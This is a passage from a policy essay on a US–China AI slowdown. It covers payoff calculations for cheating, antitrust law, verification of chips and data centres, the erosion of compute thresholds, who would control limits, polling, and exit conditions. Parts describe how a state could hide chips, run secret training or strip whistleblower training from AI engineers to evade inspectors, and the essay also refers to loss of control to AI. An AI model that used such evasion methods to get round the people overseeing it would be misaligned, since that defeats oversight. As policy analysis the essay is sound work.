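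Choosing the trigger would be difficult. Some of these signs are arguably visible already, since AI now does much of the coding at leading companies and METR thinks AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. A trigger low enough to be met by these signs would mean an immediate slowdown, which both governments have refused. American companies would also probably reach any trigger first. If only they had to slow down, China could catch up. If both countries had to, China would be slowing down because of American models, though it might accept that to keep the gap from widening.

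Wagman thinks that perfect verification is impossible, and that it is enough to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Her two conditions can partly replace each other. In the second game, suppose that inspectors catch a secret project with probability *d*, and that both countries then go back to racing. Cheating is worth 0.95 if it succeeds and 0.665 if it fails, while keeping the agreement is worth 0.693. Honesty pays if

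0.665*d* + 0.95(1 − *d*) < 0.693

so inspectors have to catch at least 90% of cheats. But if other countries also impose sanctions that cost the cheat a further 0.2, catching 53% is enough. In Carlsmith's more dangerous game, inspectors are useful mainly for reassurance, because a country that cheated alone would make itself worse off even if nobody noticed.

The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards against money laundering without a treaty or a police force. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of doing business with them, so governments often change their laws to get off the list. Similar pressure might work on a small country that hosted an unlicensed data centre. It would be much harder to use against the United States or China, because few countries could do without their trade.

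### Agreements between companies and competition law

Companies in the same country face a similar problem with more players. In the first game, you should hold back if you are at least 57% sure that your one rival will too. If you had four rivals, and any one of them could ruin the outcome by racing, you would need to be about 87% sure of each, assuming they decided independently. Leicht and Singer see the same difficulty in the real industry, and Leicht warns in their interview that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer stays outside a consensus on pacing.

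The usual way to coordinate so many companies is a contract or a law, but American competition law makes a contract risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects, while they judge many other kinds of cooperation by their overall effect on competition. A promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to delay their next models could look much like an agreement to restrict output.

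A safety motive may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

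Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious when companies agree to slow down together. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major carmakers of conspiring to hold back technology for reducing pollution, and the carmakers settled the case by promising not to do so. Companies that make such an agreement may be protecting the public, but they may also be avoiding the expense of competing, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

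Companies can still generally share information about safety incidents, develop common tests and lobby jointly for regulation, as the signers of the July letter did. They can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Such a letter would not stop customers or competitors from suing. A hostile administration could also refuse to give one, which is one way a president could obstruct a slowdown without a court ruling.

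A company that slows down on its own, as Sacks recommends, breaks no competition law, but it gets the worst payoff in the table if its rivals race.

Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty. If Congress set a waiting period, companies could obey it without making an agreement with their competitors. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law if a public agency supervised them and the companies did not discuss prices or customers. Either would remove the legal obstacle at home, but American companies would still need some reason to think that Chinese developers were slowing down too.

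## Whether compliance could be verified

A government that limits its own AI companies will want to know whether its rival is doing the same. *Verification* means the methods that parties to an agreement use to check that the others are keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the large-scale computing a country declares is what it claims to be and follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing any that it hasn't declared. Because a country could cheat through a single gap, the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest part.

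### Why most proposals count chips

The machines that train frontier AI models are harder to hide than a new training method, which can fit on a memory stick. The largest contain more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The chips come from only a few companies, including Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and, in China, Huawei and SMIC. Unlike electricity, a hall full of AI chips has few other uses. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify.

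Outsiders can miss even a large data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists more than 500 systems from public data but estimates that they make up only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Most of the rest is probably unpublicised rather than hidden, and governments have better sources than researchers, but public information alone would not be enough to verify compliance.

### Following new chips from the factory

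Inspectors would start with the supply chain. If they knew how many chips each factory made and who bought them, they could compare that total with the chips in declared data centres and look for any that were missing. The United States already licenses exports of advanced chips, so part of this system exists.

Tracking AI chips through sales records has a poor record of success. The records show the first buyer but can miss where chips go after a resale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. The think tank CNAS (2026) suggests adding location verification, which would let a supplier check where a chip has ended up.

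Chip smuggling is an imperfect guide to how an agreement would work. The smugglers had to evade American officials, but many of their chips may now sit in ordinary commercial data centres that Chinese officials could easily find. If China signed an agreement, it would have to declare those chips or risk an inspector finding them. But a government that wanted to hide chips would have far more resources than a smuggler.

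### Plan A's estimate that 98.5% of chips could be found

Tracking new chips does not cover chips already sold. Alexander gives a figure of 98.5% for these on Astral Codex Ten. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's model of a secret project, and nobody has tested it in a real search.

The underlying estimate, quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, is that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80% interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it, and it assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The authors disagreed about secret projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain about them.

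The interval is a share of the world's chips, but Alexander applies the 98.5% to China's own chips as well. If China had a fifth of the world's chips, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding 7% of its own. The United States could then account for only 93% of China's chips.

Even a small share could be a lot of computing power. The same discussion gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, and if they could all work together, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in

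10²⁶ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵) ≈ 67,000 seconds, or less than 19 hours.

The hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft bans training, in about 11 minutes, so they could train powerful models. Plan A nevertheless calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because inventing superintelligence takes a huge number of experiments and the project would have only a tiny fraction of the computing power available to monitored projects.

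That estimate depends on when the deal starts. One of the plan's authors thinks that secret projects would be much more worrying if AI were already speeding up its own development when the agreement began. The estimate also assumes that the secret project doesn't find a much better method. A critic in the discussion assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1.5 million H100s could run at least 1.5 million artificial brains once somebody knew how to build one. The author replied that hidden projects can copy algorithms but not chips, which is why Plan A expands the supply of chips and holds back algorithms. The critic then asked what would stop the project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. Under Plan A, the only obstacles would be its shortage of chips for experiments and the risk of getting caught.

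### Inspecting data centres

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can visit it and check that nobody adds, removes or swaps its chips. Under *perimeter and portal monitoring*, both countries watch every entrance that equipment can pass through. American and Soviet inspectors did this at missile factories under arms control treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this method highly feasible for AI within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras. Inspectors would need access to the footage from those cameras or, more likely, cameras of their own.

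The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear sites during construction, so that nobody can build a secret room. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. Inspectors could use satellite images, electricity records and suppliers' documents to decide where to look for undeclared sites.

With these methods, it would be hard to find a well-disguised site underground or underwater, or a project that spread its training over many small sites. But hiding has its own risks, because few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and a government that hired one would be letting more people into the secret.

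### Monitoring what the chips compute

Inspectors need to know what a chip is doing as well as where it is, because a chip can be where it should be and still be used to train a forbidden model. Checking what chips are doing is the least developed part of verification. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches to it.

A feature called *secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved software, which could log the chip's activities. *Confidential computing* would then let an inspector run a test on a company's model and see only the result, such as a pass or a fail. Nvidia and other designers already offer versions of this, and Britain's AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could hack the current versions. Inspectors would also have to trust whoever made the chip, and owners might have to replace many existing chips.

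Alternatively, a device outside the chips could copy the data passing between them, and inspectors could compare the copy with the work the operator declared. Such *network taps* could go into existing data centres, though the best ones would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware. They also don't work on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

Simple sensors could measure how much power the chips use, which gives a rough idea of how much work they are doing. Inspectors would then rerun a sample of the declared work on machines they trusted, to see whether they got the same result, and check that all the declared work added up to what the sensors implied. Sampling is surprisingly powerful. If inspectors rerun a random fraction *f* of the declared jobs and *n* of them are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is

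(1 − *f*)ⁿ

With one job in a thousand rerun and 5,000 false ones, that is about 0.7%.

Undeclared work is harder to catch because there is no record to rerun, so the sensors have to detect it. If they are accurate to within 2% in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the operator could secretly use 2,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. This error would matter much less under Plan A's high and rising ceiling than under MIRI's low one. Baker and colleagues think external devices would be most useful early in an agreement, before better algorithms make small amounts of computing dangerous.

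Plan A would also remove the fast connections between racks of chips in data centres that only run finished models. Running a model mostly involves sending text, whereas training normally requires the racks to exchange huge updates repeatedly. At one byte per parameter, a single update for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day to send at 10 megabytes a second. Some newer training methods exchange updates much less often, so removing the fast connections would slow training but might not prevent it.

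It is unclear how soon verification technology could be ready. Alexander expects it to take one or two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by the plan's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Baker and colleagues warn that an accurate system might need a device for every chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. IFP wants the US government and industry to form a consortium to build test sites and one fully verifiable data centre. One or two years is an optimistic guess until somebody has built such a data centre and skilled attackers have tried to get around its checks.

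### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Governments could avoid much of this wait by sending inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could question staff, visit data centres and read internal messages, code and records of experiments, but they couldn't change anything. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own use, and AI systems could help search them. Inspectors could start by asking what the jobs using the most computing power were for.

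Placing inspectors inside AI companies is the best answer to the claim that a slowdown has to wait for new technology. Inspectors could also enforce rules that can't be checked by measuring power use, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without a person involved. Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators is a small domestic version of this, but no country has admitted a rival's inspectors to its AI companies.

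Inspectors inside a company would still depend on the company's own records. A government that wanted to deceive them could keep the forbidden work off the shared system or move it to a secret laboratory. AI Frontiers relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data to find such laboratories. Human inspectors therefore reduce the need for new monitoring devices but not the need to find hidden chips.

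Employees might report a hidden project themselves. Agreements could protect and pay whistleblowers, and inspectors could interview staff regularly so that anyone who wanted to speak had a safe opportunity. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

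1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

With 20 people it falls to 18%, and a government would choose those 20 for their loyalty. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more people and still stayed largely secret for years. AI is also reducing the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, as human engineers might. A cheating party could have that training removed, but whoever removed it would be another potential witness.

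Governments could check compliance by spying, which doesn't require the other country's permission. Intelligence agencies already recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers, and they have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency about violations. Small countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source, and others may not believe an accusation they can't check.

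Together, these methods might be enough, though none would be alone. If three methods each had a 60% chance of catching a cheat and worked independently, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. That would deter cheating even in the low-risk race between two countries, where inspectors have to catch 90% of cheats if there are no sanctions. But a government that planned carefully would try to defeat all three methods at once, so the real figure would be lower.

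### Why a fixed limit on training weakens

Even with perfect inspection, a fixed limit on training compute would become less effective each year as algorithms improve. Many proposals limit compute because it is easier to measure than danger. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same level MIRI later chose. He expected the limit to need lowering for this reason, so his treaty would have governments review it at least once a year.

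Algorithms may be improving faster than the threefold yearly gain that MIRI's draft assumed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run of *C* operations after *t* years can do what originally took

*C* × *g*ᵗ

The table shows what this means for a limit fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP.

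| Years after the limit starts | Equivalent at the start, threefold yearly gain | Equivalent at the start, sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

Governments could lower the limit to compensate, but at the sixfold rate it would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP after two years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could complete a run of that size in about 20 days. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers.

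Some models near the frontier in 2025 were trained with only slightly more compute than the limit would allow. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. At the sixfold rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match either model within a year, and could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two and a half years.

Outsiders often can't tell which models exceed a compute limit. Companies publish so little that Scher and colleagues could confidently estimate training compute for only some models, so inspectors would need internal records. The number of models to check could also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. As spending grows, a fixed threshold covers more models, while better methods produce dangerous ones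 below it.

Thresholds remain useful for deciding which companies to examine. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. These companies have to do more to manage risk, but they can still release the models. Including some harmless models in such a rule matters less than missing a dangerous one with a ban.

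Researchers also need chips to test the ideas that later make training cheaper. That is a good reason to limit all the computing power a company uses for research, as Lifland suggests, not just its largest training run. Baker and colleagues similarly think that rules on making chips and on expensive experiments could keep verification workable for longer, but they do not think any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They think inspectors should watch the most capable systems while society prepares defences for when similar ones become cheap.

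### Whether inspectors could check research

If better methods can make a limit on chips ineffective, governments may have to limit research into those methods too. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. They worry more about a sudden breakthrough than about steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery could undo two years of verification planning with little warning, and a completely different kind of AI might hardly need large data centres.

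Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, because a researcher can have a dangerous idea anywhere and the same mathematics may be useful for both safety and capabilities. Scher and colleagues would rely mostly on interviews and intelligence, but they also describe a more practical check. Medium-sized training runs would be allowed to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in one of them would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This could catch a discovery when someone tried to use it at scale, but not while it was still on paper.

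Limiting chips might slow research enough to make a ban on ideas unnecessary. In a discussion of Plan A hosted by the AI Futures Project, one participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Another, who had worked on the scenario, preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily and let research continue, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If these personal estimates are roughly right, governments could avoid the most intrusive form of inspection, but a breakthrough that needs few chips would still be a risk.

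One critic in that discussion wanted to go further and restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances. The critic noted that Google had published the transformer and that most other AI breakthroughs had also spread freely. Secrecy would probably slow research, but it would also make violations harder to find, because outside scientists could no longer recognise a suspicious result and inspectors would have fewer independent experts to ask. Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter controls if there were political support and a way to reduce their harms.

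Interviewing a few thousand researchers works as a check on compliance only while people do the research. Once AI agents do the research, an inspector may struggle to tell whether an agent is helping a customer write software or improving a training method.

### Spying, trust and models already released

An inspector who can see enough to catch cheating can probably also steal valuable ideas. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little, because AI companies already leak. Employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack company networks. This argument is fair about today's companies but less persuasive for a country that is ahead and intends to improve its security. Confidential computing would protect secrets better by letting inspectors see only the result of a test. This kind of private monitoring isn't ready, so for now governments can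 only use human inspection, which exposes secrets.

Verification could also threaten users' privacy. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A's monitoring would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, and that governments could easily drop a promise not to store it. Plan A would guarantee zero data retention only on a small amount of computing power, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. A co-author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that people would have even less protection in an AI race. This partly answers the objection, but the co-author accepted that governments could begin the plan and later remove its privacy protections.

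Friedman's broader complaint is that verification isn't really "trustless", because each country would have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who judge the evidence. He is right that no device removes the need for trust, but countries can reduce it by designing devices together, publishing the designs, testing random samples and running separate checks that don't share a weakness. Each side then has to believe only that the other would find it hard to defeat all the checks at once, not that the other is honest.

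The same methods can do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the copies, and a person running one on a few chips would be far below the scale that Baker and colleagues propose to monitor. MIRI's draft accepts this limit and would prevent only large-scale attempts to improve such models. Plan A would ban the release of more advanced ones, although one of its authors thinks it could work without that ban. The critic who wanted security clearances was willing to leave widely used models alone, arguing that they probably couldn't cause a loss of control.

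That judgement is reasonable for models people have used for some time, but it may not hold for the next open model. If a downloadable model could do most AI research by itself, a secret project would need fewer scientists and so would have fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would then depend even more on finding the project's chips.

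## Who would control the limits and decide when to lift them

Inspectors who could search for hidden chips, read AI companies' code and close data centres would give whoever directed them a great deal of power. Limits meant to stop AI from disempowering humanity might therefore help a few officials or states do the same. Whoever could lift the limits would also strongly influence when superintelligence arrived and who got it first.

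### How international limits could centralise AI

Carlsmith supports restraint, but his main worry about it is that it could concentrate power. He worries much less about regulation within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete under its rules. An AI regulator could work the same way. A company would show its safety evidence, including trade secrets, to officials with no stake in its rivals, and would keep competing if they approved. Within one country, such a regulator would also answer Dean Ball's worry that a ban would require an official institution to build superintelligence.

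Between rival countries there is no neutral regulator to trust. Carlsmith's reasoning runs as follows.

1. The United States wants to train a more capable model and has to persuade an international body that it is safe.
2. The evidence includes the project's most valuable methods.
3. Some of the body's staff are Chinese, or might secretly work for China, so American officials assume that the methods will leak and perhaps help a hidden project.
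4. The United States can share its methods and lose its lead, or keep them and get no approval. Alternatively, the two countries can merge their projects, so that they have nothing left to hide from each other.

A merger would give the same people control of the AI and the power to regulate it. Goldstein and Salib recommend something close to this, with the United States and China jointly backing the world's best AI lab. They see it as a way out of a race in which coming second could mean annihilation. It would protect each government from the other, but everyone else would face a single dominant project. Carlsmith is more wary still of plans in which one country, even a democracy, uses AI-powered military supremacy to enforce the limits.

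According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A aims to spread the technology's power widely. It avoids the secrecy problem by publishing nearly all research. But the leading country would have to give up its lead in methods, and Carlsmith expects its security officials to resist. Friedman adds that the plan overlooks how AI could further concentrate power in China's Party-state. A balance of power between the United States and China would not protect Chinese citizens from their own government.

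The winner of an unrestricted race could hold more power than any regulator, while a slowdown would give legislatures time to prepare. But Carlsmith points out that time helps less reliably with preventing concentrated power than with alignment. Researchers seldom lose what they have learned, but a ruling group could use a pause to entrench itself.

### Safeguards against abuse

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, giving their powers expiry dates, and requiring transparency. Each measure seems reasonable but has weaknesses.

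Expiry dates force a vote, but they don't guarantee that a power will end. The US Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Separate bodies can check each other only if they have their own money, staff and evidence. If they all relied on the same company's records, they would all repeat any mistakes in them. A regulator couldn't safely publish all its evidence, because some of it would help people build dangerous AI. It could still publish its votes and reasons, and show the full evidence to experts from countries with no seat on it.

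The aviation comparison suggests that separating the power to stop AI from the power to use it would be a stronger protection. A regulator that can only refuse permission might favour one company over another, but it has no superintelligence to use against its critics. This protection would fail if governments exempted their own projects, because an agreement that stopped companies but let armies keep training models would give those armies a monopoly. Inspectors would therefore need access to military data centres, even though governments would least want them there.

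Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody anywhere is researching better algorithms would be much scarier than monitoring chips. In this respect, MIRI's proposed ban on research is more dangerous than a cap on computing power.

### Candidates for the decision

Karpf thinks the heads of AI companies should not set the pace, even if they are sincere. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf says Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products before its share sale.

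Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside would eventually apply for jobs there, and that matching those salaries would require money from funders who are invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

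This is a convincing case against relying on voluntary evaluators, but a weaker one against evaluators with legal powers. A public agency could pay them from a levy on the whole industry and bar them for a few years from joining the companies they inspect. Companies would still have to supply much of the evidence, because they know their own models best, but that doesn't justify letting them make the decision.

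**National governments** can pass laws and punish companies that break them. Friedman objects that Plan A treats the United States as if one executive controlled everything, when Congress controls legislation and spending, courts rule on property and constitutional claims, and private owners run the laboratories. This division of power would make a slowdown harder to start, but it would also help prevent abuse of an American regulator. However, a national government answers only to its own citizens, and it may want powerful AI for itself.

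**A US–China council.** Together, the two countries could restrain most frontier AI development. But they have only about a fifth of the world's people, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. The Centre for Future Generations warns that AI could concentrate power among those who control its supply chains and threaten everyone else's sovereignty, particularly the European Union's.

Countries that build no frontier AI differ in bargaining power. The Netherlands and Taiwan could withhold the machines and chips that developers need, while Brazil and Nigeria have no comparable leverage. Under a US–China council, such countries might depend on AI services that the two governments could cut off. Without limits, they might depend on a few foreign companies. They therefore have reason to want both a slowdown and a vote on the limits.

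An international agency could control the limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 countries, but it relies on the UN Security Council to punish violations, and the United States and China can each veto the Council's actions. An AI agency built this way could expose cheating by either country but could not stop it.

Giving more countries a veto also makes decisions harder. If NATO's 32 members and China all had to agree, and each was independently 95% likely to do so, the chance of agreement would be

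0.95³³ ≈ 18%

One compromise would require the United States, China and a large majority of other members to consent before anyone raised a limit. The two powers could still defy the rest, but they would have to do so openly.

### What the public wants

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27% answered "about right". The share who said "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. In a poll by The Economist and YouGov (2026) from 29 May to 1 June, majorities in every party and age group also said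 AI was advancing too quickly.

Pollsters get different results when they offer respondents different answer choices. The table compares Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Fox News poll described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

| Poll | Date and sample | Choices | Result |
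|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | December 2025, registered US voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, about 20% |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

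The share answering "too quickly" was almost the same in the Pew and AP-NORC polls, so the people who chose Pew's "not sure" option seem to be mostly those who would otherwise have been content with the pace. Quinnipiac's result is more useful for choosing between policies. More than three-quarters of respondents wanted AI companies to stop or slow down, but only 30% chose stopping. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported a preference for slowing development but not halting it.

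Polls that ask about a ban find more support. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a bill that would also ban superintelligence, and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building it. Some of these people would probably accept a slowdown if pollsters gave them that option.

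Much less is known about opinion elsewhere. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that data from most countries are sparse. The two countries together have about 5% of the world's population. In an early 2025 YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, 60% of British respondents favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

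These polls are good evidence that Americans have not consented to the present race. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% also supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. But wanting AI to slow down is different from agreeing to a particular treaty or to a council that enforces it. Consent in the surgeon's sense would also require people to understand what they might lose by waiting, which pollsters can't explain in a short question.

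Americans also distrust the people who could impose limits. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. A January Fox News poll found only 36% confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. Some of the 52% may have been thinking of criminals, but a limit that left the strongest AI with a few governments would do little to reassure the others.

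### Conditions for lifting a limit

Finke looked for exit conditions in major agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found no criteria for ending a whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. The agreements mostly explain how a single member can leave before then. That suits a weapons treaty, since nobody expects the spread of nuclear weapons to become safe, but most supporters of limits on AI expect to lift them one day.

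Finke proposes four criteria for judging an exit condition, in this order of importance:

1. *Accuracy*: the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
2. *Sovereignty*: a country can leave if its view of the risks changes.
3. *Verifiability*: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. *Precedent*: similar conditions have worked before.

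Finke's grades for seven types of condition are judgements, not measurements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
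| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the limits, but somebody has to define that progress. An expert council could estimate the chance that unrestricted development would cause extinction within, for example, 25 years. Governments might reject its answer because they are more or less cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment.

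The council could instead lift the limits once AI passes a technical test, but AI could pass one without being safe. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

A long period without accidents would be weak evidence too, because models below a limit may be safe even if stronger ones are not. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident deliberately.

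Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. A cap on training compute would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the member countries would have to accept them. If the countries couldn't agree in time, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Finke based the plan on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to study the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Because AI develops faster, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the exit conditions.

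A member could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This is shorter than the twelve months in MIRI's draft, so members could respond sooner if an outsider suddenly started to catch up, but it would also be easier for a member to leave and race.

Five years may also be too long to wait for the organisation's conditions, because better training methods would steadily weaken a fixed cap. A dangerous system might become possible within the cap before the conditions were finished.

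The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep limits in place until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. That would guard against one careless regulator, but a determined minority of scientists could prevent a consensus indefinitely. Carlsmith prefers staged approval, in which regulators set a standard for each new level of capability and adjust it if unapproved projects are catching up. This is more practical than a single decision about superintelligence, and people could learn from each stage. But it needs a permanent regulator, which companies could lobby at every stage.

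### Lifting too early and never lifting

A regulator can lift a limit while AI is still dangerous, perhaps causing a loss of control that nobody can reverse, or keep it after AI has become safe, so that people go without the benefits and officials keep powers they no longer need. A ban can become permanent without anyone choosing that, because each year's extension can look reasonable by itself. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no real agreement could prevent superintelligence forever.

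Requiring more approvals makes regulators less likely to pass an unsafe system but more likely to refuse a safe one. Suppose five bodies judge each system independently, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, whether the system is safe or unsafe.

| Rule | Unsafe system approved | Safe system refused |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 20% | 20% |
| Three of the five must approve | 6% | 6% |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 67% |

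Five bodies deciding by majority vote would approve fewer unsafe systems and refuse fewer safe ones than a single body would. If they had to be unanimous, they would almost never approve an unsafe system, but they would refuse two out of three safe ones. That may be acceptable if developers can reapply with new evidence, since at these odds a safe system would pass on about its third attempt. If the refusals came from a lasting disagreement, it might never pass. And if all five bodies relied on the same faulty test, they would do no better than one, with a 20% chance of approving an unsafe system under either rule.

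Much also depends on what happens when countries can't agree. Under Finke's proposal, members have to agree to an extension, so a country that wanted to race could block it and let the cap expire. Under an agreement with no end date, a country that benefited from the limit could keep it by refusing every proposal to lift it. Negotiators could instead let the limit rise by a small, fixed amount each year unless a majority voted to stop it. Neither one government's refusal nor a missed deadline would then decide whether the limit stayed in place. But better training methods would already be making more capable AI possible under the same limit, so the yearly increase might have to be zero or negative.
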